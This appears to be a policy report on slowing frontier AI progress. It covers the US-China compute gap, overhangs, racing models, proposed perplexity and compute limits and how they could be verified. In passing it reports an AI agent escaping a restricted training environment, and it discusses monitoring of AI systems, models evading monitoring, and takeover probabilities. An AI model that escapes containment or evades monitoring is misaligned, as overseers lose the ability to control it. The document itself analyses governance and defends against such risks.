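When two sides have nearly equal software, the side with more chips can run more AI systems. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers this advantage more important than a few months' lead in research. If progress plateaued and both countries had identical software, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its laboratories, companies and armed forces. Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead in compute partly to American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

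That advantage could shrink over a long contest. If China's stock of chips grew each year by a factor 1.5 times as large as America's, a ninefold gap would disappear in about five and a half years. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that time may favour China because it could learn to make advanced chips at home and may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. That industrial strength would also help it build power stations and data centres.

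Adoption also matters more when the models stop improving. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI stays at its mid-2026 level. In the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, faster than people could fix them. A country whose companies and agencies install patches quickly would gain more from such a model than a country that built it but left its own networks unpatched. Adoption matters for armies too, because they have to change their training and procedures before AI helps them much. Nobody has good evidence of which country would adopt AI faster over a decade.

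Skilled people would probably help followers more than they do now. At a 1.3-fold annual gain, a researcher's knowledge would stay current about four times as long as at a threefold gain. Engineers who changed employers would therefore bring more knowledge that was still useful, and universities would have time to teach methods that today might be out of date before students graduate.

### Early and late automation

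Forethought compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably get there first, and better software will drive most of the acceleration. Governments will have little experience with AI and no binding international agreement on it. If it takes until 2035, the leader could be a different company, a government project or China. If it takes until 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

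Forethought expects a slower takeoff if automation comes later. AI will probably automate the fast software loop before the slower hardware loops, so a late explosion is more likely to depend on chip production. Late automation would also suggest that each improvement is difficult or expensive, which would slow the takeoff. A software explosion favours the developer with the best model and a large stock of installed chips, while an industrial explosion favours the country that can build factories fastest.

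The two researchers behind the note separately guessed how likely a decisive strategic advantage would be for each date:

| AI does all AI research by | First estimate: United States gains the advantage | First estimate: China gains it | Second estimate: any country gains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% | 10% | 90% |
| 2035 | 55% | 30% | 75% |
| 2045 | 35% | 50% | 60% |

The two estimates differ on how much slower progress reduces the chance of domination. In the first, the chance that either the United States or China gains the strategic advantage falls only from 95% to 85%, and China replaces the United States as the likelier winner. In the second, the chance of domination falls by a third.

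The first estimate also puts the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources at about a quarter for both 2027 and 2045. If the United States dominates, the chance of a small group seizing power there falls from 22% for 2027 to 7% for 2045, because institutions have more time to prepare. But Chinese dominance becomes five times as likely, and the researcher puts the chance of such concentration in that case at about 50%.

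Forethought calls this a rough note, describes some of the inputs as "illegible guesses", and says that a different date might have looked best if it had done the exercise on another day. The conclusion that later automation improves China's chances is more reliable than the percentages, because it follows from the fact that America currently leads in both models and chips. Most of the recent forecasts for automated AI research are closer to 2027 than to 2045.

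### Whether a slow contest is safer

Slower progress gives the weaker side more time to adopt countermeasures before a small lead becomes decisive. Forethought adds that governments would get more warning of each problem and could use AI systems still under human control to help solve it. People trying to control a strong AI system may also need trusted, weaker systems to monitor it, and this works less well if each new system is far more capable than the last.

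But a longer contest also leaves more years for something to go wrong. Forethought suggests that the risk of war between great powers may be unusually high in the years before superintelligence, and that engineered pandemics may become easier to cause before defences are ready. Two of its researchers put the chance of a catastrophe other than an AI takeover or an extreme seizure of power at 1.5% to 3% if automation comes by 2027, and 4.5% to 5% if it comes by 2045. The increase is small because a slower pace gives governments time to prepare.

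The risk of war may be highest when takeoff is neither very fast nor very slow, because a rival can then see that it is losing but has no time to make a deal. In a very fast takeoff, one side might win before the other realised it had a reason to fight. In a very slow one, the two sides would have time to negotiate a treaty.

Slower progress makes a small lead less useful for a surprise attack, but can give the leader more time to build things. In the case where both developers slow on the same day, the leader has 25 months before the follower catches up, about as long as it takes to build a very large data centre. But its software is only 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's, so it would also need an advantage in chips or industry.

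### Stored-up progress

Slowing the use of better AI doesn't necessarily slow the growth of the software methods and chips that developers could use later. Suppose a limit stops companies from training stronger models for two years, while the efficiency of software methods triples each year and the stock of chips doubles each year. When the limit ends, the companies have methods nine times as efficient and four times as many chips, so they can train with 36 times the effective compute. Two years of progress could then arrive in the months it takes to finish a training run.

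People in AI policy call this store an overhang. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, distinguish three kinds. A limit on models leaves unused algorithms. A limit on the chips used for research leaves compute that a company can move back. A delay before companies use a finished model leaves the model itself in reserve. Someone can also steal algorithms or a model during the slowdown, which could speed up a rival that never agreed to slow down.

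The figure of 36 is an upper estimate. Researchers must train large models to fully test methods that work only at large scale, and investors may stop paying for chips that developers can't use. Governments could also raise the limit in small steps. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the later rush does more damage than the extra time prevents. They would limit research into new algorithms as well as the training of new models.

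An unplanned plateau could have the same effect. Anthropic thinks that if today's methods reach a limit, progress might need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. If companies kept building data centres during the plateau, whoever found the idea could apply it to far more hardware than exists now. So even if the plateau had erased the leader's advantage, it could end with one developer suddenly far ahead. That developer might be small, but a rival with more chips would gain more once the idea leaked.

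### Pausing alone

Any company could pause on its own immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would accomplish little, because it would change who leads without starting the wider discussion that a slowdown is meant to make time for. If the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could be less safe.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates as 20 September to 1 October. In eleven days, a rival whose software improves threefold a year would gain about 3%, or about 39% at ten times that pace. A company that pauses alone therefore loses more ground when progress is faster, though that kind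 of acceleration would also give it the strongest reason to stop.

A pause by the leader can also slow the follower. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less to steal. If half of the follower's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the leader, its efficiency would grow 1.7-fold a year without that help instead of 3-fold. It would then need a year to close a six-month gap instead of half a year. This slowing helps the leader only until the follower catches up, and distillation may well account for less than half of Chinese progress.

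Parrack argues that the United States can slow down and stay ahead because it has nine times as much compute as China. Count China's total compute as one unit, and suppose American companies used only 15% of their compute to improve AI capabilities while Chinese companies used 64%. America would still have 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 units for that work and China 0.64, a ratio of about two to one. Parrack considers the objection, among others, that China might pool its chips when the United States can't. If three American companies each had a third of the American compute, each would have only 0.45 units for that work, less than a single Chinese project with 0.64. The argument also fails if export controls fail.

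### A model of racing

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explained in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) why a leader may cut back on safety even when it knows the danger. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

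A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's capability, the leader can afford a safety level of:

s = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, e is 0.5, and the leader chooses safety s = 0.4. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind, so it has no reason to race. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by overtaking it, so the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With e at 1 the chance would be 80%, and with e at 0.2 or less the leader could take every precaution.

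Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them increase the danger. More surprisingly, they found that better information about one another's capabilities also increases it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. Publishing measures of progress without an accompanying agreement among the companies could therefore make a race worse.

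Slower progress doesn't automatically give the leader more room for safety. A three-month test uses up half of a six-month lead, whatever the pace of progress. The leader can be more careful if its lead in time grows, as it does when both sides slow on the same day. An agreement can also help if it lowers enmity or sets a minimum level of safety for everyone. The model leaves out factors such as repeated races, copying and punishment for cheating. It also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, which a slow takeoff makes less likely.

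### Agreed limits

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing automated AI research through international coordination. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines "pacing" as choosing a speed, faster when safeguards are adequate and slower when they are not, whereas a pause stops progress and risks restarting it from a worse position.

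Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
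2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei considers the 2023 calls for a pause premature because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, but called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

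In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They favour measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

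A limit on speed and a limit on capability affect the contest differently. If both developers in the example slow to 1.3-fold a year, the leader keeps its 1.7-fold advantage and its lead in time grows to 25 months. If both can instead improve at any speed up to a level the leader has already reached, the follower catches up within six months. Leaders therefore have more to gain from a speed limit, and followers from a capability limit. But if the leader keeps discovering better methods while it waits, it can pull ahead again as soon as the capability limit rises.

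Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own scores, but pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining, not what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has better perplexity than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit could have stopped the weaker model first.

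Kaplan also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unwanted aims. He wants to track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research as well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds Anthropic's point that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models, which is the same overhang problem.

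In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Across 19 open reasoning models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the leading closed models behave the same way, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75% of the old pace. The true slowdown could be smaller, because companies would probably try harder to improve later training if they couldn't improve pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. They still favour the limit as a first step that companies could strengthen later.

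A limit on research compute would cover both stages of training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that a company use no more than 15% of its compute to improve capabilities and the rest for customers, safety research and safeguards. The company in their example now uses 64% for capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They consider that too short to solve the main safety problems but long enough to prepare a lasting agreement. The diverted compute would remain available for a later jump in capabilities.

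### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Each kind of limit needs different evidence, and each has its own loopholes:

| Limit | What inspectors have to check | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Scores on a shared set of texts, and the training method behind them | Worsen the score without weakening the model |
| Research compute | What every large group of chips is doing | Hide chips, or describe capability research as something else |
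| Delay before internal use of a new model | Every place where the model could run | Run the model on chips outside the inspection |
| Complete pause | That all developers near the frontier have stopped | Train in secret |

Perplexity is easy to measure but also easy to distort. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues expect inspectors to catch a trick that obvious, but inspectors would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. They might also have to train the model further to find abilities the company had hidden.

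Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every limit short of switching off the chips depends on knowing how companies use their chips. Without that knowledge, a company could promise not to use its newest model for research and then break the promise on unmonitored chips. He proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to each kind of work and that independent auditors check the reports. Counting only the largest training runs would miss a lot. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

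The auditors would also need a definition of capability research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but then the company couldn't move compute to safety research. In the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that their basic method isn't robust enough for companies determined to cheat, and estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reports using the 15% limit could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the limit.

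Good inspection also conflicts with secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing perplexity scores shows competitors where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). An evaluator can keep such secrets and report only whether a company complied, but the other companies have to trust the evaluator. Finding an evaluator that both Washington and Beijing trust would be much harder.

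### Agreement between the United States and China

By November 2026, the American government had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei praised. A hotline can help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, from the Center for American Progress, urged the two countries to use their AI dialogue in September to define urgent safety concerns and share research. IFP, an American think tank, recommended that they also develop joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify an agreement.

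Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement to do this would have to cover several companies in more than one country and specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic compares the task to nuclear arms control, where governments took decades to build inspection systems and trust. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and ordinary businesses use the same chips. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

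The two countries would also have different reasons to sign. An equal slowdown would preserve the American lead in models, so China would have little reason to accept one unless it feared the technology or got something in return, such as more chips. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while negotiating, which makes slowing down safer for the United States but gives China less to gain. A shared limit on capability would suit China better, because its developers could catch up to the limit. The United States would then rely on its larger stock of chips for its advantage, and on inspectors to check that China stopped at the limit.
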